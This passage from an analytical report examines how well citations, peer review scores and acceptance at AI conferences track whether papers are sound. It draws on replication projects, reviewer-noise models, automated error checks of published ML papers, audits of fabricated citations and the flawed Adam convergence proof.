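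At least one comparison outside social science suggests a positive link between citations and replication. In cancer biology, fully replicated studies had more citations in policy documents and patents than studies that replicated partly or not at all, according to *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023). The figures come from a demonstration of ways to display data and were not formally tested. Citations of this kind also reflect practical use, which may track soundness more closely than academic citations do.

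### Replication rates in SCORE

The largest replication project in these fields, SCORE, reported its results in April 2026. It was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and drew its papers from business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these claims, 151 (55%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 24 gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The replication rate was 49% when each paper counted equally, however many of its claims were tested.

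The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This means a typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation in an outcome to about 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only positive results, including some that chance had inflated. Small replication samples probably don't explain the drop, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

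The replication rate of about one half depends on how success is defined. Thirteen definitions gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest required the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error. The most lenient pooled the two studies, so a strong original result could make a weak replication count as a success. López-Nicolás pooled each pair of studies using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals, but 59% to 81% of pairs still showed evidence of some effect.

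SCORE has not shown that citations or journal rank predict replication. The replication paper did not look for predictors, but a companion preprint, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the replication outcomes with a range of other possible signs of credibility. Ignoring direction, the median correlation was 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Individual correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55, so some signs may be much more useful than others. Human and machine forecasts of replication did somewhat better, with a median correlation of 0.23.

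Passing one kind of check was also weak evidence of passing another. SCORE tested reproduction, replication and robustness (whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give similar results), and no two of these had a correlation above 0.30. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), teams exactly reproduced 77% of papers that shared both data and code, but only 11% of those where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing data and code therefore makes a result much easier to check, but a successful rerun is only weak evidence that the finding would hold in new data.

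### What happens to citations after a failed replication

If researchers stopped citing findings that failed to replicate, citation counts would become more informative as papers aged. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations to failed papers after the replication projects published their results. However, their data end in early 2020, less than two years after the replications of *Nature* and *Science* papers came out. The data are compatible with failed papers losing about three of the 16 extra citations they received each year relative to the others.

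A longer study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), did find a decline. It estimated that 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate received an average of 14% fewer citations over the next 14 years than they otherwise would have, and that the loss grew with time. Earlier studies had given mixed results, according to Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’* (2023). A slow decline would explain the disagreement, since studies with short follow-up would miss it. The correction is still small, because a paper that would have gained 100 citations still gains 86 on average.

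Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined about 2,000 papers that cited findings that had failed to replicate, all published after the replication projects appeared, and only 12% acknowledged the failure or mentioned that the evidence was mixed. The share was 15% for *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics. It did not rise steadily over time. In psychology, it was 10% in 2016, 8% in 2017, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019. Critical citations are therefore too rare to explain why the papers that failed to replicate had more citations.

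Retracting a paper also lowers its citations, according to earlier research that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy mention. Journals can mark the retracted paper itself, whereas citing authors have to search for a failed replication. But retraction doesn't always stop people from repeating a claim that has already spread. *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study linking a vaccine to autism 12 years after publishing it, and UC San Diego notes that people still repeat the claim.

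### Authority from citation alone

A claim can also gain authority without anyone testing it. In 2009 Greenberg described a biomedical claim that had become accepted through citation alone. Suppose one paper suggests that a drug might reduce inflammation. A second paper cites it as saying that the drug does reduce inflammation, and twenty others cite the second. A reader who searches for the claim will find 22 papers that appear to support it, but its only basis is the original suggestion.

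*Micropublications*, which proposes a format for linking scientific claims to their evidence, describes citation distortion as common and largely ignored in discussions of why results fail to replicate. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* distinguishes mistakes in a reference's details, such as a wrong date, from statements that the cited paper does not support. Unsupported statements do more harm and are harder to spot, because finding them means reading the cited paper. The format proposed in *Micropublications* would let readers trace each claim through its citations to the original data and methods, or find that there are none.

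Citation works much like an informational cascade, except that authors who cite each other can state a claim more strongly at every step, while judges in a cascade copy a verdict accurately. Readers can check for this quickly, and without technical skill, by comparing a claim's wording in a recent paper with its wording in the paper where it began.

### Applying the results to AI research

The findings about how authors cite probably apply best to AI research. Researchers in any field can overlook a failed replication or cite a paper for more than it showed, and AI researchers, like psychologists, have long reference lists and little time to check them. Few of the papers that cite an AI paper probably warn of problems with it, so readers have reason to search separately for replications and critiques.

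The replication rates do not carry over to AI research. Most of the psychology experiments sampled a limited number of people once, so a lucky sample could produce a positive result. Researchers can often run an experiment on a language model thousands of times, which removes much of that luck, but the result may still depend on the model, the prompt or the scoring method. AI papers could replicate more often or less often than half the time, and for different reasons. The SCORE rates are most relevant to AI studies with human participants, such as surveys or experiments on how people respond to chatbots.

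The replication results don't justify assuming that highly cited AI papers are less sound. The negative link between citations and replication is uncertain even within social science, and it may be absent in psychology. For AI methods and software, the link may even be positive if using a result tests it. The evidence doesn't apply to forecasts and conceptual arguments about AI, because they contain no experiment to repeat.

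A direct test would take a random sample of AI papers, attempt to replicate each one, and compare citation counts among papers of the same age from the same conference. If 60% of the more-cited half replicated and 50% of the less-cited half did, being in the more-cited half would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The test would need roughly 770 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than four times as many as SCORE replicated.

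## What peer review scores at AI conferences measure

Researchers lack a large sample of replicated AI papers, so they cannot compare acceptance with replication directly, but they can test whether two groups of reviewers would accept the same papers. The less the groups agree, the less closely acceptance can track soundness.

### How a conference reviews a paper

Authors submit anonymous papers through OpenReview, a website that hosts peer review for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The organisers reject submissions that break the rules and assign each remaining paper to three or four reviewers and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Each reviewer writes a report and gives the paper an overall rating. At ICLR, reviewers also score soundness, contribution and presentation separately, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

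The authors then answer the reports in a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their ratings during a discussion that can last for weeks. Some authors with low scores withdraw their papers instead. At ICLR 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior organisers make the final decisions. Area chairs can depart from the ratings but mostly follow them. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that, among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher final average rating than a randomly chosen rejected one about 94% of the time.

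By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. A reviewer can rarely rerun an experiment in three hours.

### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

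These figures make the process look more consistent than it is, because both committees rejected most papers and so agreed on many of them by default. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and the share was also about half in 2014. The 2021 figures imply that a committee accepted about 22.7% of papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. Acceptance does carry information about a paper, since a paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and about a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

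Committees disagreed for several reasons, and in some cases one found an error that the other missed. For a reader interested in soundness, this is the most worrying kind of disagreement, because it reflects more than a difference in taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that making NeurIPS more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. They found no sign that reviewing had become noisier since 2014, although the conference had grown enormously.

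Much of the disagreement is about papers of middling quality. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), an earlier analysis placed about 45% of NeurIPS 2015 papers and 30% of NeurIPS 2016 papers in a "messy middle", where reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

### Review noise at ICLR

Organisers can estimate how consistent reviewers are without the extra work of running a second committee. Soon after the first experiment, Price (2014) pointed out in a guest post, *the nips experiment*, that the estimate requires only knowing how much the scores of one paper vary and how much papers vary from one another. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applied a model of this kind to ICLR's public scores from 2017 to 2025 and checked it against the NeurIPS experiments. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matched the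 23.0% found in the 2021 experiment.

Arbuzov and colleagues used a similar model to study the ratings reviewers give before any rebuttal. Each paper's quality, s, is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each reviewer perceives x = s + e, where e is a random error, and rounds x to one of the levels on the rating form. The variance of e is the review noise, v, so two reviewers' perceptions of the same paper have a correlation of 1 / (1 + v). The researchers estimated v and the cut-offs between rating levels by finding the values that best explain how often each combination of ratings occurs, which requires no reviewer identities or review texts.

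At ICLR 2027, 764 papers received the lowest rating from all three of their reviewers. The fitted model predicts 632 such papers, which is much closer than the 247 predicted by a model in which ratings are unrelated to the paper.

To see how the noise affects decisions, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated each year's conference. They accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round ratings, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2024 and 2025.

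| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Review noise | Correlation of two reviews | Accepted papers in the top 32% by quality | Papers in the top tenth rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

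The rise in noise seems to come from smaller differences between papers' ratings rather than from careless reviewing. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because reviewers gave fewer high ratings. The variance among ratings of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The share of 8s, which mean a clear accept, dropped from 12.0% to 7.8%. By 2025, about 59% of all ratings were 5s or 6s, which mean just below and just above the standard for acceptance. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the new submissions included fewer outstanding papers or reviewers had become reluctant to call a paper outstanding.

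Rejections of top papers jumped in 2027 mainly because ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one and papers had an average of 3.1 reviews, down from 3.9, when the ratings were collected. In the simulation, 21% of papers then tied at the average rating where the acceptance line fell. When Arbuzov and colleagues changed only the noise from its 2026 value to its 2027 value, the share of top-tenth papers rejected rose by about one percentage point, out of a total rise of eight. The review count comes from a snapshot on 6 November, so late reviews may have reduced the effect.

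"Quality" in this model means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, including shared tastes and mistakes. If every reviewer admires ambitious claims, ambitious papers have high quality by this definition, and an error that every reviewer would miss does not lower a paper's quality. As Arbuzov and colleagues say, the study therefore measures consistency and not correctness.

### What discussion does to the scores

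ICLR's reviewers agree much more after discussion. Among 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. The decline in consistency that Arbuzov and colleagues report is visible only in first-round scores, since Huang found no significant trend after 2017 in the final scores.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion had brought each committee closer to a common truth about the paper, the correlation should have risen more. The small change suggests that reviewers learned little that another committee would also have learned, so their increased agreement is weak evidence that they understood the paper better. However, some authors put more effort into their replies to the committee that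 seemed likelier to accept the paper, which would have pushed the scores apart.

At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings and lowered 1.5%. Most of the raised ratings had been below the other reviewers' ratings of the same paper. About three in ten papers had one rating at least two points below all the others, and the reviewer who gave it raised it about half the time. These papers were accepted 53% of the time when that rating was raised and 19% of the time when it was not.

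A lone low rating may come from a reviewer who misunderstood the paper or from the only one who noticed a serious flaw. Raising the rating later was right if the authors fixed the flaw or showed that it wasn't one, but if the reviewer simply gave way to the majority, the conference lost its most useful evidence of the paper's soundness. Readers can't tell from the public scores which of these happened, or whether the rating changed before or after the area chair decided.

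Arbuzov and colleagues tested what would happen if reviewers changed their ratings only to defer to the other reviewers. They simulated first-round ratings, then adjusted each one by an amount drawn from real changes to ratings that had started at the same level and a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase. But the share of selected papers that were in the top 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Only about a third of the newly selected papers were in that top 32%, compared with half of those they displaced. The results for 2024 were similar.

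This result shows that agreement can rise a lot while selection gets worse. The worse selection is unsurprising, since the simulated changes contained no new information about the papers and so mostly added noise. Real rebuttals do contain information, but they would have to improve selection by about four percentage points just to cancel this loss.

### Scores and later citations

Review scores correlate only weakly with how often other researchers cite accepted papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores with the logarithm of citations per month. Among accepted papers with at least one citation, the correlation was 0.085 at NeurIPS 2022 and 0.103 at NeurIPS 2023, so scores explained about 1% of the variation. At ICLR, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 between 2018 and 2023. Of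 the separate scores on review forms, impact and clarity were most closely related to the overall score.

A follow-up to the 2014 experiment seven years later gave a similar result. The correlation between quality scores and citations was only 0.051 for accepted papers, but the link was clearer among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* attributes the weak correlation to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, which are all fairly high. A correlation shrinks when one of its variables varies little. This probably accounts for part of the weakness in Hoepner and colleagues' figures too.

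Results for rejected papers vary with the sample. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between human scores and citations among the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. These papers were chosen for their citations, so they are a poor guide to rejected papers in general. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured influence by disruptiveness, which is roughly how far later work builds on a paper instead of on its predecessors. Average disruptiveness was almost identical for 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected ICLR papers, and review scores did not predict it.

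Authors may know better than reviewers which of their papers will attract citations. Before reviewing began at ICML 2023, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions by quality. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted these papers' citations over 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. The table shows average citations for each author's best and worst papers, as judged by the author's ranking or by the review score after rebuttal.

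| Papers | Author's highest-ranked | Author's lowest-ranked | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The differences by self-ranking are statistically significant, but those by review score could be due to chance. However, the comparison for accepted papers depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The averages cover 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it is in. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations by self-ranking and 11 by review score. The authors' advantage over reviewers is more convincing for rejected papers, where no single paper dominates.

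Su and colleagues also report that authors had ranked 17 of the 22 most-cited papers first. This result is less impressive given that 797 authors ranked the 1,527 papers in the analysis, so up to about half of all the papers were somebody's first choice. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that co-authors sometimes disagree about the quality of their joint papers, and suggests there may be no objectively right answer.

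None of these studies tests soundness. Authors may rank a paper first because they expect its topic to be popular, or promote their favourites harder afterwards. Reviewers could also be good judges of soundness even if their scores correlate weakly with citations, since other researchers may cite papers for different reasons.

### Scores in different research areas

A rating of 5 may mean something different for a paper on AI safety than for one on computer vision, because different people review them. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into detailed topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

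That eightfold difference is between the extremes of 55 topics, each with roughly 80 papers at that score. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 percentage points between the top and bottom five topics, compared with the 46 observed. The median difference between two topics in 2026 is more typical, at about six points, and chance could explain much of that too. Xu and colleagues' tests of all topics together do show a real effect, but P values between 0.005 and 0.03 are modest evidence for so large a dataset.

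Acceptance also seems to depend on how fashionable a topic is. At ICLR 2025, the acceptance rate averaged 40.5% across ten fast-growing topics, such as AI agents and mathematical reasoning, and about 27.5% across ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. New topics may attract better researchers, or reviewers may find them more interesting. If reviewers' interest is the reason, acceptance should count for less in fashionable areas, which in the past few years have included much of AI safety.

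Xu and colleagues do not claim that papers with equal scores are equally good, or that the differences are unfair. An area chair may know that reviewers in one field are generous and adjust for it, but outsiders who see only the score cannot.

### Review quality and reviewers' confidence

Researchers often complain that reviews are getting worse. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, sampled up to 1,000 reviews from each year of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology. They measured how much each review contained, how clearly it told authors what to change, and how closely it tied its comments to the paper. Neither median quality nor the quality of the worst 10% of reviews declined consistently. The lowest-scoring review, from ICLR 2019, recommended marginal acceptance and consisted only of "I will add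 it tomorrow", which the reviewer never did.

One explanation for the complaints is that a growing conference produces more bad reviews even if their share stays the same. Another is that review quality has fallen in a way these measures miss. These measures reflect how useful a review is to authors and organisers, but a long, specific and well-referenced criticism can still be wrong.

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, used GPT-5 to check reviews for incorrect factual statements. It compared one review of each accepted paper at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 with the paper and the authors' replies. It found at least one incorrect statement in 61% of the ICLR reviews and 78% of the NeurIPS reviews, though most statements were correct (88% at ICLR and 81% at NeurIPS). Rao and colleagues validated this method on only a small set of reviews, so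 the exact figures are uncertain. ICLR's longer discussion period may also have given authors more chances to confirm that a criticism was right.

Reviewers' confidence predicted these errors poorly. It had a correlation of 0.16 with the share of a review's factual statements that were correct, 0.05 with how well the reviewer supported criticisms, and −0.05 with how much of the paper the review covered. Rao and colleagues describe these correlations as not statistically significant, but the 0.16 correlation, though weak, is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of more than 4,000 reviews. Review length predicted correctness better, with a correlation of 0.30. An earlier study that used human annotators found no link between confidence and review quality.

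Reviewers seem to report their confidence sincerely. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that reviewers' confidence scores match how much they hedge in their reviews, and that papers with more confident reviewers are more likely to be rejected. Confident reviewers also agree with each other more. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the noise at ICLR 2023 was 2.7 between two confident reviewers and 4.0 between two less confident ones. By 2025, these figures had risen to 3.9 and 5.1. A confident review is therefore some evidence that other confident reviewers would agree with it, but much weaker evidence that its statements are correct.

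### The ceiling on acceptance as evidence of soundness

Disagreement between reviewers limits how closely their scores can track any property of a paper. Imagine the average rating that a paper would get from an unlimited number of reviewers. The rating from one panel is this long-run average plus a deviation that depends on who was on the panel. The deviations average zero for every paper, so they cannot be correlated with soundness or anything else that is fixed about the paper. This gives a simple limit:

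correlation of a panel's rating with soundness ≤ √(correlation between two panels' ratings)

The limit still holds when reviewers find an error by luck, because the chance of that already lowers an unsound paper's long-run average score. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' final scores correlated at 0.586, so neither committee's scores could have correlated with soundness at more than 0.77. For the first round of ICLR 2027, the model gives a correlation of 0.36 between two panels of three reviewers, which limits the correlation with soundness to 0.60.

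The table shows how likely an accepted paper is to be sound given these limits, if half of all submissions are sound and the conference accepts a quarter. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is in brackets. The column for a perfect match assumes that the sound papers are exactly the top half by quality, as Arbuzov and colleagues define it. Its figures come from their simulations, run with either a noise of 2.45 (their earlier estimate for NeurIPS) or ICLR 2027's noise, scale and number of reviews. The next column assumes that soundness and quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5.

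| Reviewing | Soundness matches shared quality | Correlation of 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 76% (3.1) | 50% (1.0) |
| NeurIPS noise | 90% (8.5) | 69% (2.2) | 50% (1.0) |
| ICLR 2027 | 80% (4.1) | 65% (1.9) | 50% (1.0) |

If noise were the only problem, acceptance would still be fairly strong evidence that a paper is sound. The correlation between reviewers' shared judgement and soundness matters more. At a correlation of 0.5, a conference with no noise would do worse than the noisy ICLR of 2027 would if reviewers' shared judgement matched soundness perfectly. Adding reviewers reduces noise, which moves a conference closer to the top row of the table but not to a column further left. Moving left would require reviewers to spend more of their time checking whether papers are right. Nobody can tell from review scores which column a conference is in, so estimating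 that requires checking the papers independently.

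## Errors found in published AI papers

### An AI check of 2,500 papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers drawn at random from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research. The check covered only objective mistakes, such as an invalid step in a proof, a wrong calculation or a number in the text that contradicts a table. It did not assess experimental design, or whether the results would replicate or support the headline claims. It would therefore miss most faults in data and experiments, such as those behind some corrections to scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data or computing power).

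GPT-5 first listed possible mistakes in each paper. A second pass rechecked the list, removed false alarms and marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result or its interpretation, or mislead a typical reader.

| Venue | Papers | Years | Flagged mistakes per paper | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 only | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
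| ICLR | 1,600 | 2018–2025 | 4.49 | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 2021–2025 | 4.68 | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 2022–2025 | 5.28 | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Overall, papers averaged 4.66 flagged mistakes, and 99.2% had at least one. Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of the total. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor. For example, one paper's text gives 500 steps for a procedure, while its table gives 1,000. But an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control divides one probability distribution by another in a case where the ratio does not exist, which invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. In an ICLR 2021 paper, a theorem about neural networks that process graphs is false as stated, and two graphs with two unconnected points each are enough to disprove it.

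### How reliable the counts are

Bianchi and colleagues estimated the checker's precision, the share of flagged mistakes that are real, by splitting 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag among themselves for review. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, or 83%. Many of the false alarms came from PDF conversion errors, such as a lost square root sign. The researchers were judging their own system and could see its reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. A review by outside experts who did not know which mistakes the checker had flagged would have been a stronger test.

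The counts of substantive mistakes are less certain. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker had marked 76 as potentially substantive and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The share of the checker's substantive flags that were right could range from 48%, if it had also marked all 53 false alarms as substantive, to 82%, if it had marked none of them. A reasonable guess is about two thirds, which assumes that substantive flags are false alarms as often as other flags.

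The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to estimate recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker flags. The checker found 60% of them overall, with rates ranging from 67% for mathematical mistakes to 54% for wrong cross-references. If natural mistakes are equally hard to find, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because five papers are a small sample and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than accidental ones.

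The number of flagged mistakes also rose, from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file in 2024–2025, which gave the checker more text to search, but the rise remained when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

### Why TMLR does not do better

TMLR asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, not whether the paper is important. In the pooled figures, TMLR papers have more mistakes than conference papers, although they should have fewer if this focus on correctness removed many mistakes.

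This is partly because the samples cover different years. The ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when papers had fewer flagged mistakes. In 2025, TMLR's average was between those of ICLR and NeurIPS. The gap of about five percentage points between TMLR and NeurIPS in substantive mistakes could also be due to chance.

Length also complicates the comparison between venues, because longer papers have more places for mistakes. TMLR has no fixed page limit, and the researchers controlled for length only within NeurIPS. If TMLR papers were just 13% longer than NeurIPS papers, the two would have the same number of flagged mistakes per page. Length is a less likely explanation for the gap in substantive mistakes between TMLR and ICLR. If such mistakes were spread evenly over pages, TMLR papers would have to be about 64% longer than ICLR papers to account for it. TMLR may also publish a higher share of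 theoretical papers, which have more formulas that could contain mistakes.

Even a fair comparison between venues would show little about the effect of peer review, because the venues may receive different submissions. TMLR's reviewers could have removed many mistakes from papers that began with more of them than papers submitted elsewhere. But reviewers told to focus on correctness may still not have time to check a 20-page appendix.

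### The missing test of reputation

Bianchi and colleagues did not separate papers chosen for oral presentation at a conference from other papers, or compare error counts with citations or awards. No other study appears to have done so, so the most direct test of whether reputation tracks valid derivations in AI research is missing.

The checker could be used to compare error rates in rejected and accepted papers. It costs less than $0.50 per paper, and OpenReview hosts many papers of both kinds. If 30% of rejected papers and 24% of accepted papers of similar length had a potentially substantive mistake, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,700 papers in total and cost less than $900 in computing. Most of the money would go to experts who confirm the flagged mistakes. The same method could compare papers chosen for oral presentation with other accepted papers,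 or highly cited papers with less cited ones from the same year.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Such a test depends on how well AI systems find errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as contradictions between sections, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers, as well as clean copies to measure false alarms.

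The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each main system found. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines long. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several models with tools that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

| System | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt |
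|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 51.1 | 11.9 | 37.3 |
| Skepthical | – | 76.7 | – | 70.6 |

The significance of an AI reviewer finding no errors can vary greatly with the model and its instructions. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews of conference papers, found only 1.7% of the errors in machine learning papers. A small model would probably do badly anyway, but this result shows that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find errors.

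Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%, but mathematical flags were much less reliable. A computer algebra tool marked 67% of the leading systems' mathematical flags on machine learning papers as false. This is hard to reconcile with the 83% precision that Bianchi and colleagues reported. Since 54% of their flags were mathematical, a 67% false alarm rate among those would have limited their overall precision to about 64%, even if every other flag was right. Bianchi and colleagues' second pass may have removed many bad flags, or the algebra tool, which is part of Skepthical, may have rejected valid ones. Zubeldia and colleagues compared their automated judgements with a person's on only one paper, and only for planted errors, so their study cannot show which explanation is right.

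AI review systems are especially likely to miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to catch those 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

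Errors that researchers made by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a 2025 test on 91 real errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best AI model of the time found only about 21% of them. Current models should do better, but no planted-error benchmark can replace a test on real errors.

### Fabricated citations

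Some papers containing references invented by language models have passed peer review. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting such references, reported 100 of them in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fabrications, but an academic audit found a similar rate. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 AI and security papers through an automated checker, which flagged 2,530. A team of 16 spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The invalid citations appeared in 1.07% of the papers, and the share rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, a study of high-performance computing,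 Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) found that 13 of 353 conference papers from 2025, and none from 2021, contained citations with titles the researchers could not trace.

More than 70% of the automated flags in the GHOSTCITE audit were false alarms, so an audit without a manual check would have overstated the problem. The first version of İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (January 2026) made this mistake. It reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research led to no existing work. İlter withdrew the figure in November, after rechecking it in response to a reader's question.

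The original program read citations from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It joined valid identifiers to the text that followed them, failed to find the combined strings, and counted the references as fabricated. It also counted fragments of tables as citations and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged as fabricated matched a reference that İlter now considers fabricated.

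For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Only 13 of the 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, less than a hundredth of the original figure. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. Nine combined parts of real publications, for example by attaching a real paper's identifier to invented authors and an altered title. GHOSTCITE used a program that checked only titles, which can miss such references, so its figure of 1.07% may be too low.

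A fabricated citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up that reference, which makes it more likely that they skipped other checks too. It does not make the paper's result wrong, and no study has tested whether substantive mistakes are more common in papers with fabricated citations.

### The proof in the Adam paper

Adam is the most popular method for training neural networks, including large language models. At each step of training, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v, and changes each parameter by −α × m / √v, where α is the step size. Two settings, β1 and β2, determine how slowly old gradients fade from m and v.

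Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in a paper at ICLR 2015, which included a proof that it converges on a class of simple problems, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. Reddi, Kale and Kumar found that the proof was wrong in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented at ICLR 2018). The proof assumes that √v / α never decreases, where v is a running average of squared gradients and α is the learning rate, so that Adam never becomes more responsive to new gradients. But v shrinks as a large gradient fades from the average, and √v / α can then fall.

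Their counterexample has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is a large positive number on every third step and −1 on the other two. If the large slope is 3, the slopes add up to +1 over three steps, so the best choice is x = −1. The table shows how far x moves, as a multiple of the step size, once the averages have settled (with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1).

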